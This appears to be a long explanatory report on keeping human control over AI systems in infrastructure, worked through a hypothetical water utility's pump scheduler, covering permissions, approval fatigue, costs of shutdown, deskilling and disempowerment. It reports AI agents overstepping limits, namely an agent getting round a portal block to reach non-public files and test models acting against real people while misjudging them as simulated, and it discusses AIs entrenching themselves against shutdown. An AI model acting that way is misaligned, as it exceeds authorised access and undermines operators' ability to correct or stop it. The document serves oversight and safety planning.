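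Sharma and Pursiainen treat the modes as parts of one arrangement, so a utility might use several at once and switch between them in an emergency. Their paper is mainly about robots and other AI with a physical body. In banking, finance and public administration, they see such machines mostly guarding buildings, with a person on the loop. In energy, transport and water, the appropriate mode varies with the task. A system's sector is therefore a poor guide to how much oversight it needs. The water utility, for example, has tasks suited to each of the four modes.

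The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas or electricity. The Act requires that such systems be designed so that people can oversee them, including, where relevant, with built-in constraints that the system cannot override. It does not ban full automation. A 2024 technical report from the standards body ISO covers the use of non-AI safety functions around equipment that AI controls. For the utility, such a function could be a switch that stops a pump when the tank is full, whatever the AI system recommends.

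### What the security agencies ask of operators

The December 2025 joint guidance on operational technology is more cautious about full automation than Sharma and Pursiainen, who would use automation where people are too slow. CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners ask operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, partly because AI may itself be too slow to meet the strict timing requirements of industrial control.

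The two positions are easier to reconcile if they refer to different kinds of AI. A small predictive model inside a pump controller can respond quickly, but a general-purpose model in a distant data centre is poorly suited to tasks that must finish within milliseconds. Ordinary automation without AI may also work, and the agencies want operators to consider established technology before buying anything new.

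In the agencies' fictional example, an operator wants AI to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The operator sets its requirements before it recommends the system. False alarms must be rare, and moving the data must use no more than 80% of the network's capacity. Success would mean 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. A utility that writes down targets like these before a trial can hold the supplier to them afterwards.

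The agencies prefer that the operator push data out of the plant network and give the AI system no standing access into it, so that an intruder who takes over the AI system has no ready-made route to the pumps. Tests should start on separate equipment and become more realistic before the system is introduced into live operations.

Operators should keep an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them, and log the components' inputs and outputs. The AI system needs its own identity in these logs so that an investigator can tell its actions from an engineer's. Staff should learn to check its output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or the sound of a machine.

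The agencies want operators to be able to return every process that uses AI to manual operation or conventional automation. Operators should decide in advance how poor the AI system's output has to be before they switch, and their incident plans should explain how to bypass or replace the system. Suppliers should disclose where their models run, whether the product works without a constant internet connection, and any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

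This guidance is voluntary. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that current international AI standards mostly cover office and business systems. AI may also fail to meet the safety certification that industrial equipment needs. An operator that follows the guidance has good reasons for the limits it sets, but no certificate showing that those limits are sufficient.

### Limits for the water utility

The table applies these ideas to the AI system that recommends pump schedules. It is an illustration, not an industry standard, and a utility would need its own engineers to check every row. The last column lists what would still limit the damage if a person approved the wrong thing or the system acted without approval.

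| Action the AI system could take | Allowed? | Who approves it | Physical limit if approval fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read tank levels and power prices | Yes | The operations manager approves the list of data once | A one-way link carries data out of the plant network and nothing back in |
| Recommend tomorrow's pump schedule | Yes | The engineer checks it and types it in | Float switches stop the pumps when a tank is full |
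| Start or stop a pump | No | The engineer decides and acts through the control system | The AI system has no connection to the pump controllers |
| Change the chlorine dose | No | The treatment manager follows the existing procedure | The dosing pump is too small to deliver a dangerous dose |
| Change a pump's protection settings | No | The chief engineer signs a paper form | The settings are behind a locked panel |
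| Book a repair crew | Draft only | The shift supervisor sends the booking | The crew padlocks the pump's power switch before starting work |
| Ask staff for more access | No | A review group considers written requests from staff | None |

The arrangement without write access still applies in the first three rows. The schedule arrives on the engineer's office computer, and she spends a few minutes a day transferring it to the control system.

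The physical limits cover less than the approvals do. A float switch stops a tank from overflowing, but it can't stop a schedule from leaving the tank slightly too low for a week or letting the water go stale. Those failures develop slowly, so the engineer has time to notice them if she is looking. The last row has no physical limit because no switch can prevent a tired supervisor from agreeing to a reasonable-sounding request, so no supervisor should be able to widen the system's access alone.

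### Permissions that widen one at a time

A utility that abandons its limits usually does so through a series of small decisions. During a dry summer, a manager might let the system control one pumping station at night. The trial goes well, so the utility extends it to the other eight stations. Later it lets the system silence alarms classified as false, because they keep waking the duty engineer. Each request seems modest compared with the previous one, and nobody checks the system's permissions against the original table of limits.

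Stix and colleagues expect this even of operators who start out careful, partly because of the economic and competitive pressure that Sabien describes. People may also misjudge the system or knowingly accept more risk for more functionality.

Reviewing each permission separately also misses the risks of combining them. Permission to read a confidential file may be harmless until the system can also send email. Four permissions make six pairs to check, and eight make 28. Reviewers would do better to compare the complete list with the one the utility first approved, and ask whether managers would accept the whole list if they were seeing it for the first time.

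### Approval that becomes routine

Approval can fail even when nobody changes the rules. Suppose the utility lets the system start pumps only after the engineer approves each start. If the system makes 40 requests a day and one in 1,000 is bad (both figures are invented), she will see a bad request about every 25 days, among roughly a thousand good ones.

If the reviewer catches 95% of the 14.6 bad requests made each year, fewer than one gets through (14.6 × 0.05 = 0.73). If habit reduces her catch rate to 50%, about seven get through. The procedure has not changed and the records still include a human approval for every action, but in practice her role has become closer to human-on-the-loop supervision than human-in-the-loop approval.

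With a physical limit that stops nine out of ten of the bad requests the engineer misses, 0.73 bad requests a year would get through when she is inattentive, the same number as when she is attentive and there is no limit. This calculation assumes that the limit works equally well against the mistakes she catches and those she misses. If the engineer and the switch that enforces the limit rely on the same faulty level sensor, they may fail together.

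Sharma and Pursiainen warn that a constant stream of alerts and suggestions can overload operators, who then respond late or misread something important. CISA and ASD's ACSC describe a similar problem with false alarms, and add that operators who rely on AI may miss safety information that the AI has missed. They may also lose the skill to work without it.

The utility would do better to ask for her approval only on decisions with serious consequences. It could also test her attention by occasionally showing her a deliberately bad schedule on a training system. The share of bad schedules she catches would be better evidence of her attention than a log of 14,600 approvals.

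### Systems that exceed their scope

An AI system can also exceed a limit that nobody has loosened. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent got round a block on certain information. It reached non-public files. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes this as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

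The harm appears to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the information it accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". The portal was an old system, and the minister responsible has asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected platform.

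For an infrastructure operator, the most important detail is that the agent belonged to OpenAI. The playbook's method limits what an operator's own system can do, and no table of permissions for the Australian government's AI would have protected the portal from an agent the government had not deployed. A utility has to assume that outside agents will also reach its public website and customer accounts, and that some will not stop when the site refuses a request.

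The second case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it did 122 test runs of hacking ability across several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them from one model, according to Cyber Daily. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* attributes most of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and some to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

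The one-in-twelve rate does not apply to a water utility. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. Neither model is sold in that configuration. The attempts failed and caused no known real-world harm, according to the technical report that Willison (2026) quotes. Even so, AISI changed its testing procedures and called the incident a sign of "a shift in the risk landscape", as MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports.

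AISI researchers later studied Mythos 5 in simulated versions of the same test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model's reasoning often treated the people it targeted as part of a simulation, for invalid reasons. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results, though the problem was particularly pronounced in Mythos 5.

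This weakens one of the safeguards in the guidance on operational technology. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest that operators request clear explanations with AI output so that people can check it. An explanation may help the engineer find an unintentional error in a pump schedule. But if a model can answer correctly about a limit and then cross it, or justify crossing it with poor reasons, neither its answer nor its explanation can substitute for leaving out the connection that would let it cross the limit.

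How quickly people notice a problem also matters. AISI's security team started investigating within an hour of spotting unusual data transfers on 28 July, according to Cyber Daily, but the activity had begun on 25 July. Government systems did not detect the Medicare breach, and OpenAI did not notify the government until 10 September, 84 days after it happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays within the government as well. The water utility's logs will be of little use during a night-time failure unless they trigger an alarm and someone on shift has the authority to disconnect the AI system.

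## How dependence raises the cost of switching a system off

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how an organisation can keep its legal authority over an AI system and physical access to it, yet find it harder to intervene because it no longer has a workable alternative. For example, a night-shift worker at a water utility may have the authority to disconnect the system and a switch within reach, and still leave it running.

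### Why someone with a switch might not use it

Safety engineers have a method for working out why people fail to act in time. STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, which can happen even when every part works as designed. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the technique based on it, looks for such failures in advance. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply both to AI. At the water utility, the four steps of an STPA might go like this:

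1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. One loss is a district without water, and one hazard is a tank below its firefighting reserve.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who gives commands and what feedback they get. The operations manager can disconnect the AI system, and tank readings help her judge whether it is working.
3. List the ways each command could be unsafe. She might never disconnect a faulty system, disconnect a sound one in the middle of a fire, act only after a tank has run dry, or reconnect the system before anyone has fixed the fault.
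4. Explain how each of these could come about.

A manager may never disconnect the system because she is unwilling to, even though she knows she should. Barrett and colleagues trace this unwillingness to four kinds of dependence. Economic dependence means the organisation relies on the AI for revenue or a competitive advantage. Operational dependence means taking the AI offline would disrupt the service. Political dependence comes from powerful investors who resist limits on their returns. Psychological dependence affects decision-makers who have staked money and reputation on a project and find it hard to admit that it should stop.

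The paper treats AI that resists shutdown to pursue its own goals as a separate problem. A system that obeys every command can still stay on for years because nobody orders it to shut down.

Barrett and colleagues offer their list as prompts for analysts and do not measure how often each scenario occurs. They also study only the simple case of people overseeing a single system containing AI, and leave out its interactions with other systems.

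### A rule for when to stop

The utility should stop the system when *p* × *H* > *C*, where *p* is the chance that the system causes a particular harm in the coming year, *H* is the size of that harm in money, and *C* is the cost of stopping, including any savings the utility gives up. The highest risk the utility will tolerate before stopping is therefore *C*/*H*, which rises with the cost of stopping.

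Suppose *H* is $100m, for a long loss of supply across the region. (All of the utility's figures are invented.) In the first year *C* is only $0.4m, because the engineer can go back to writing schedules herself. The utility should stop the system if the risk is above 0.4%. Some years later the system sets the schedules itself, and *C* has risen to $12m. The utility now tolerates a risk of up to 12%.

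| Part of the cost of stopping | First year | Some years later |
|---|---|---|
| Lost savings on electricity and labour | $0.3m | $1.0m |
| Staff and tools to schedule pumps without the AI system | $0.1m | $3.0m |
| Changes to other systems that use its schedules | $0 | $4.0m |
| New tests and approvals | $0 | $1.5m |
| Move to another supplier's system | $0 | $2.5m |
| Total (*C*) | $0.4m | $12.0m |

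If a test then reveals a fault that puts *p* at 5%, the expected harm is $5m. In the first year, the manager would disconnect the system immediately. Some years later, correctly applying the same rule, she would leave it running with the same fault because $5m is less than $12m.

A low cost of stopping also makes the decision easier when nobody knows the risk precisely. If the threshold is 0.4%, a manager who can't tell whether the risk *p* is 5% or 15% should stop the system in either case. If the threshold is 12%, she has no clear answer, because the right choice depends on which figure is correct.

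A manager who applies the rule one year at a time can be misled. At 5% a year, the chance of at least one such harm in five years is about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵), or $23m in expected harm. Stopping would cost $16m over the same period, including four more years of lost savings at $1m each. So she could decide every January to continue, even though stopping would have been cheaper over the five years.

The threshold also depends on whose losses count. If households and businesses would bear $70m of the harm and the utility considers only its own $30m, it will tolerate a risk of up to 40% (12 ÷ 30). Stopping the system also leaves some risk. If staff running the pumps by hand have a 2% chance of causing the same harm, perhaps because they are out of practice, the threshold on the full $100m rises from 12% to 14%.

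### Alternatives that disappear

At first the utility keeps the engineer's spreadsheet, the old forecasting software and enough night staff to run the pumps. All of this costs money, and in a normal month nobody uses it. Later the software licence lapses, a night post stays empty after a retirement, and a new pumping station opens without a manual control panel. None of these changes gives the AI system new access, so a review of its permissions would miss them.

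If the cuts save $0.5m a year and reversing them would cost $3m, the savings cover that cost in six years. Even with a 10% chance each year that the utility has to stop the system, the expected cost of reversing the cuts is only $0.3m a year, so the finance department can reasonably call them a good deal. But adding $3m to *C* also raises the tolerated risk by three percentage points, which the budget does not show.

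### Systems that need the output

Other software at the utility now also uses the pump schedules. One program buys electricity for the hours when the pumps will run, another books repair crews, and a third orders treatment chemicals. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to. If the manager disconnects the scheduler at midnight, the purchasing program may keep buying electricity for pumps that nobody plans to start.

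Suppose six systems use the schedule and each has a fallback with a 90% chance of working. If the fallbacks are independent, the chance that all six work is 53% (0.9⁶). The manager therefore has a 47% chance of disrupting at least one of these systems when she disconnects the scheduler.

But the fallbacks may not be independent. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish common-mode failure, in which one weakness affects several services, from propagation, in which one failure causes the next. If all six fallbacks rely on one network link that has a 10% chance of failing, and nothing else can fail, there is a 10% chance that they all fail together. Some failure is less likely than it would be with independent fallbacks, but any failure disables all six. Sienicki and Sienicki also cite a 2010 mathematical study of failures that cascade between interdependent networks, but they caution that applying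 it to real infrastructure requires evidence about the actual connections.

The same problem came up in the UK when the government rejected Lord Clement-Jones's "kill switch" amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, agrees that such a switch would not work. It argues that most large organisations run thousands of interconnected models, agents and outside services, so shutting them all down to stop one agent would do more damage than the agent. It recommends instead that organisations know which credentials and network paths each agent can use, so that they can revoke its access to one system and leave everything else running.

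The article gives no figures, but the stopping rule supports its advice. Suppose the utility can remove the system's write access for $1m, cutting the yearly risk from 5% to 1%. This prevents $4m of expected harm, so it is worth doing even if removing the whole system for $12m is not.

### Tests and approvals

A safety approval may cover the whole arrangement that the assessors examined, including software, staffing and procedures. If a utility removes the AI system, the approval may not cover what is left. The old manual procedure may have had approval too, but for a control room with one more engineer on the night shift. How much the utility must retest depends on the regulator and on how much has changed.

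The need to recertify a system before reconnecting it matters most when the evidence of a fault is weak. A manager who could disconnect the system for a night and reconnect it in the morning might do so whenever a schedule looked odd. She would wait until she was almost sure of a fault if the system had to pass four months of tests before it could return. A requirement meant to keep unsafe systems out of service can therefore delay the disconnection of a system that may be unsafe.

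Dropping the tests would create a different danger, because staff could wrongly decide that a system they had taken out of service was safe and put it back. Barrett and colleagues identify this as an unsafe action in their example of an intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to look for bomb threats in chat messages. A regulator could avoid both problems by approving the manual procedure in advance and requiring new tests only before the AI system returns to service.

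### Reliance on one supplier

Switching costs are what a customer has to spend to change suppliers, apart from the new supplier's price. They can be high for language models even when two products accept the same requests. *The Model API Is Tier 0 Now* (2026), a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, compares models with databases. A standby copy of a database returns the same data as the original, but a second company's model returns something different. Engineers correct their instructions to a model case by case, so the instructions gradually come to fit that model's quirks. Another model may format its answers differently, add unrequested comments or refuse different requests.

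At the water utility, one such instruction might be to ignore blank readings from the fourth pumping station, where a sensor often drops out. Another model might interpret the instruction more broadly and ignore a real failure. The blog post is one engineer's account, not a measurement, but a utility can check the claim by giving a second model the same instructions and the data from 100 past days, then having an engineer count the usable schedules.

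High switching costs also weaken the utility's bargaining position. If leaving costs $2.5m, the supplier can raise its charges by almost that much over the life of the contract before switching would save the utility money. The supplier can also refuse requests unrelated to price, such as notice before the model changes.

A buyer may have few other suppliers to choose from. Because a few developers supply most of the language models in business software, two competing pump-scheduling products could run on the same model. The buyer may not realise this, because many companies can see only part of their AI supply chain. TechRadar gives the example of a European company that moves its AI work to a data centre in Frankfurt, where the application still calls a model hosted elsewhere.

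Concentration can also raise the cost of stopping just when the risk rises. If forty utilities use the same product and a serious fault comes to light, they will all want to replace it in the same month and will compete for the few engineers who can do the work. A utility that estimated its switching costs in a normal year, assuming it would be switching alone, will have underestimated them.

Customers sometimes have to stop using a model against their wishes, as with the Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026. Timing then matters a great deal. Few institutions depended on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when a US government order led Anthropic to suspend them in June 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *When the plug gets pulled*. Fable 5 had been public for barely a week, and only a small group of partners could use Mythos 5.

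### People with a stake in continued use

The stopping rule assumes that whoever decides will weigh only the costs to the utility. But the operations manager may have argued for the AI system, and the board may have promised customers lower bills. The supplier will also have a view. Money already spent does not belong in *C*, because the utility cannot get it back by continuing, but the person who approved the spending may count it anyway.

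The manager's own incentives can also conflict with the rule. If *p* reaches 15%, the expected harm is $15m, so the utility should pay $12m to stop. But everyone will see the $12m bill without being able to see the accident it prevented. If she leaves the system running, there is an 85% chance that no accident happens that year and nobody asks about her decision.

A period without accidents makes a system even harder to switch off. Barrett and colleagues describe organisations that relax their safeguards after such a period, although they may only have been lucky. If the utility's yearly risk of an accident is 5%, it has a 77% chance of going five years without one, compared with 95% if the risk is 1%. Five years without an accident are therefore weak evidence that the risk is 1% and not 5%, but a board may find them convincing.

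### Systems that make themselves hard to remove

So far, people have created all the dependence. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks argues that competition between AI systems could add to it. Natural selection can occur outside biology wherever there is variation, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. He expects AI systems to meet all three conditions.

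He then imagines two AIs, one easy to deactivate and one tightly integrated into daily operations. People are more likely to deactivate the first, so the second survives and spreads. Suppose 100 utilities buy each kind, both are equally faulty, and each year utilities remove 20% of the easily deactivated systems but only 4% of the integrated ones. After five years, about 33 of the easily deactivated systems remain (100 × 0.8⁵), compared with about 82 of the integrated ones (100 × 0.96⁵). A supplier planning its next product would probably copy the integrated one.

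Neither system in this example has to want to survive. Hendrycks also makes the stronger claim that an AI could improve its chances of survival by making its operator unwilling or unable to shut it down. It might argue that a system anyone can easily deactivate is less reliable, or make people rely on it for basic needs. Hendrycks and colleagues extend the argument to infrastructure in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They argue that AI systems may help build infrastructure so complicated that only AI can operate it, and that they could become embedded in society in ways people cannot reverse.

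Hendrycks supports the argument about selection with analogies rather than data on which AI systems organisations remove. One of his examples, Internet Explorer, also shows the argument's limits. Microsoft's monopoly protected the browser because some websites required it and users could not remove it. People still abandoned it as it became slow, insecure and incompatible with newer sites, and Microsoft issued the final version in 2022. However, leaving was easy because anyone could try Chrome while Internet Explorer stayed on the computer, whereas a water utility cannot let two systems command the same pumps.

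The evidence for deliberate entrenchment is weaker. The agents in the Medicare and AISI incidents exceeded their scope, which is different from making an operator depend on them. Laboratory tests of whether a model resists a shutdown command cover only part of Hendrycks's claim, because they measure what the model does when told to stop, and dependence may take years to build. An operator should therefore plan for the effects of selection, which requires only ordinary buying decisions, and treat deliberate entrenchment as a possibility. As a cheap precaution against both, the utility should not ask the AI system, or its supplier alone, to estimate what removing the system would cost.

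### The comparison with electricity

A good objection to the whole argument is that people can control something they cannot do without. Societies depend on electricity far more than on AI, and they have not lost control of it. The US grid was already too important to switch off by 1931, yet grid operators still keep voltage and frequency within narrow limits, and they can usually disconnect a faulty power station without cutting off its customers.

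The comparison works because people depend on electricity but much less on any one generator. The water utility would be in a similar position if it needed a good pump schedule but could get one from several sources.

| Feature | Electricity | AI system that sets pump schedules | When the comparison holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Power from any station runs the same pump | Another model may respond differently to the same request | The utility has tested a second source of schedules |
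| Checking | A meter shows whether the voltage is right | A poor schedule may look reasonable for days | Staff can check the output against a simple standard |
| Stability | The physics stays the same | The developer can change the model | The utility can keep a tested version until it has checked the next one |
| Backup | Hospitals keep generators and test them | The utility may have cut its manual fallback | The utility pays for a fallback and uses it regularly |
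| Choice | Current makes no decisions | The system decides when pumps run, and can advise people about its own future | It does not hold |

Narrow AI meets most of these conditions. An engineer can compare a demand forecast with the next day's actual demand, and can replace the forecasting model with another that produces the same kind of number. A general-purpose agent meets few of the conditions if it acts overnight, changes with each update and sends its output to six other systems.

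People have kept control of electricity while depending on it, but this took work. Societies developed circuit breakers, common standards, spare capacity and regulators with legal powers, and large blackouts still happen. The example gives no reason to expect people to keep control of other technologies they depend on without similar work. Even that work might not be enough for an AI system much more capable than its operators, because the system could try to persuade them to leave it running, which a generator cannot do.

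### Signs an operator can measure

Control often weakens before anything goes wrong, as staff become complacent or their understanding of a system falls out of date. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and a formal review of each change, and they treat the absence of these checks as a warning sign. If AI use is growing faster than safeguards across US infrastructure, as Pendleton and colleagues say, the cost of switching a system off may rise for many operators before they have estimated it. The water utility could track the following measures every year.

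| Measure | How to obtain it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of stopping (*C*) | Finance and operations staff estimate it together | It grows faster than the savings from the system |
| Tolerated risk (*C*/*H*) | Divide the cost of stopping by the harm, including harm to customers | It exceeds the risk the board accepts elsewhere |
| Time without the system | Disconnect it in a planned test and record how long normal service lasts | The time gets shorter from one test to the next |
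| Linked systems | Count those that use its output and those with a tested fallback | The first number rises faster than the second |
| Time to approval | Ask the regulator how long a return to manual operation would take | It is longer than the service can run without approval |
| Results from a second model | Give it past cases with the same instructions | Fewer of its schedules are usable each year |
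| Decisions not to stop | Log the estimated risk and the reason each time | Staff cite the cost of stopping more often than the low risk |

The log of decisions not to stop takes almost no work to keep, and it would show the change that the stopping rule predicts. An early entry might read "risk about 1%, disconnected until repaired", and one from some years later "risk about 5%, too expensive to stop". Calculating the tolerated risk takes more work, but the board can compare it directly with its other decisions. If the directors would spend money to reduce a 1% yearly chance of a $100m loss at a dam, they should know they are accepting a risk of up to 12% from the pump scheduler.

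## How people and institutions lose the ability to take over

The stopping rule assumes that someone at the water utility can run the pumps after the manager disconnects the AI system. If the staff have lost the skill, the utility cannot restore it overnight, whatever it spends. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how operators lose this skill in 1983, when industrial automation was far simpler than today's AI.

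### The ironies of automation

In an automated plant, the operator watches the equipment and takes over if it goes wrong. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, points out that taking over requires the manual skill to stabilise the process and enough understanding to diagnose the fault and then shut the process down or restore it. People build these skills through practice, and operators get very little of it in an automated plant.

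She cites studies of process operators who had to move a plant's output to a new level. Experienced operators did this smoothly and quickly, with few actions. When inexperienced operators tried, the output swung back and forth around the target. The finer parts of the skill, such as judging how strongly to respond and when, fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic system may perform like a beginner.

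Suppose a storage tank is 80 cm below its target level, and every hour the operator changes the pumping to correct a fraction *k* of the gap. Each hour's gap is (1 − *k*) times the previous one. If *k* is 0.5, the gap shrinks to 40 cm, then 20, then 10. If she has forgotten how strongly the tank responds and *k* is 2.2, her corrections are prompt and in the right direction but so large that the gap grows, leaving the tank 96 cm too high after one hour and 115 cm too low after two.

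Bainbridge wrote that by removing the easy parts of a job, "automation can make the difficult parts of the human operator's task more difficult" (quoted in Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation*, 2020). The Human Factors 101 article adds that people need time to switch from monitoring a process to controlling it.

Bainbridge described another irony in how designers treat the operator, as the aviation blog Inner Airmanship (2018) recounts. They see her as unreliable and try to eliminate her, but still leave her the tasks they cannot work out how to automate, often with little thought about how to support her. At the water utility, the AI system might write the schedule on 360 ordinary days a year and leave the engineer the five days when a burst main coincides with a power cut. She would then face those five days without the practice she used to get from writing the schedule on ordinary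 days.

The studies Bainbridge cites compare experts with beginners, so they do not show anyone losing a skill. Fortune (2025) mentions earlier evidence from aviation that professionals have relied too much on automation at the expense of safety. But a pilot who trusts the autopilot too much may still fly well without it. Detecting a loss of skill requires measuring how people perform without automation, before and after they start using it.

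### Colonoscopies in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues made such a comparison in medicine in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer.

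In late 2021, four Polish colonoscopy centres introduced AI that marked possible growths on the doctor's screen. After that, they used the AI on some days and not on others. Researchers compared only examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before the centres introduced it and 648 from the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the tool. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

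Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors found adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000. After adjusting for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. Marcin Romańczyk, who led the work, told Fortune that the result surprised him.

The study was observational, so something else that changed in the same months could explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors or a different mix of patients could have lowered the rate. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also said in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of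 skills* (2025) that there were several reasons for caution about blaming AI alone.

The rate with AI switched on is also hard to interpret. In an analysis of 20 randomised trials, AI raised detection by 8.1 points. Yet the Polish doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of their AI-assisted examinations. This was below their earlier rate without AI, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. The doctors may have become so much worse that the tool could not make up for it, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

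Two other details weaken the result a little. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed almost the same at about 0.06 per examination. The rate also fell most at the two centres where it had started highest, which would be expected if those centres had just had an unusually good three months. But it fell at all four centres, and the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas.

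Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. Three months is a short time for someone with decades of experience to forget how to recognise a growth. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

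An engineer who has only stopped paying attention might recover on her first night without the AI system, but one who has forgotten how to write a schedule would need retraining before she could take over.

Applying the result to control rooms takes some guesswork. The Polish doctors still did the whole examination themselves, whereas a system that sets pump schedules takes over the engineer's entire task, so she may lose more skill. But she usually has hours to notice that a tank is low, while a doctor has seconds to spot a growth.

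The study does support one precaution, measuring how well staff work without AI before the utility installs the system. If the utility instead waits a year and then compares nights with AI to nights without it, the AI could look good partly because the staff have got worse. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility about the randomised trials in their own field.

### When nobody can teach the skill

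A utility can also lose an ability through staff turnover, even if the remaining experts keep their skills. Suppose 12 employees can run the pumps by hand, and each year 15% of those remaining leave without a trained successor. After five years, about five are left (12 × 0.85⁵). If a takeover lasting several days requires four people, two for each 12-hour shift, the utility loses the ability in the seventh year. Nobody decides to give it up, and the utility may not notice when a resignation leaves it with too few people.

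For now the utility could borrow engineers from a neighbour, but only if the neighbour has kept the skill. Other utilities that bought the same AI system have had the same reasons to stop training people.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how a whole community could lose knowledge when its members rely on AI. In the model, a good decision combines general knowledge, which everyone shares, with knowledge of the particular case. People who make the effort to learn help themselves and add to the shared knowledge. For example, an engineer who works out why a pumping station behaves oddly in cold weather may put the answer in a handbook that other utilities use. If an AI agent gives her a good pumping schedule anyway, she has less reason to investigate, and if she doesn't, the answer won't be added to the handbook.

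According to the MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, in the model moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, but with very accurate AI the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the benefit. People in the model must keep learning to sustain general knowledge, and the outcome can depend on whether the stock of that knowledge stays above a critical level. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and its results do not show that any profession is near that level, but they do give a reason to worry about good AI systems as well as bad ones.

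### Why institutions might stop serving people

So far the people in charge have wanted to take over and lacked the skill. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, describe a broader loss, in which the institutions people would use to take over no longer respond to them. This is the gradual disempowerment that Chin and colleagues' account of many small delegations resembles. The argument has six steps:

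1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly serve people, although they often do it badly and nothing guarantees that they will continue.
2. People keep these systems in line by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because the systems need human work and thought.
3. AI takes over more of that work as organisations that use it outcompete those that do not. Both kinds of influence then weaken. A state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits, for example, has little incentive to give its citizens a say.
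4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The loss spreads from one system to another. Companies that gain from replacing workers can spend some of the money on influencing law and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to protect human jobs.
6. In the end people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and they may even struggle to meet their basic needs.

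The argument does not require any AI system to disobey its instructions or conspire with others. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that making each system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent the outcome, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

If a manager at a water utility ordered the night shift to cut off a district that had voted against a price rise, the staff could refuse, and she would know that she could not run the pumps without them. An AI system that carried out every authorised command would remove this check without any change to laws or voting rights.

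David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, made two historical comparisons in an interview with Robert Wiblin. English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth it created. Kings once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads. Both examples show that a group can keep its property or title and still lose power. But the power went to other people, many of whom lived better as a result, so the examples are weak evidence of what happens when it goes to machines.

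### A model of who decides

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, propose a way to measure this kind of loss. Their report for the US research organisation RAND uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Its central idea is the decisive coalition, a group that can settle a decision if its members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would leave it unable to settle the decision.

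The model tracks which coalitions are decisive, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. Suppose the utility has a five-member emergency committee that decides by majority vote. Any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. The table shows what happens if the utility gives the seats to AI systems one at a time.

| Committee | Minimal coalitions | All human | All AI |
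|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10, with three members each | 10 | 0 |
| Four people and one AI system | 10, with three members each | 4 | 0 |
| Three people and two AI systems | 10, with three members each | 1 | 0 |
| Two people and three AI systems | 10, with three members each | 0 | 1 |

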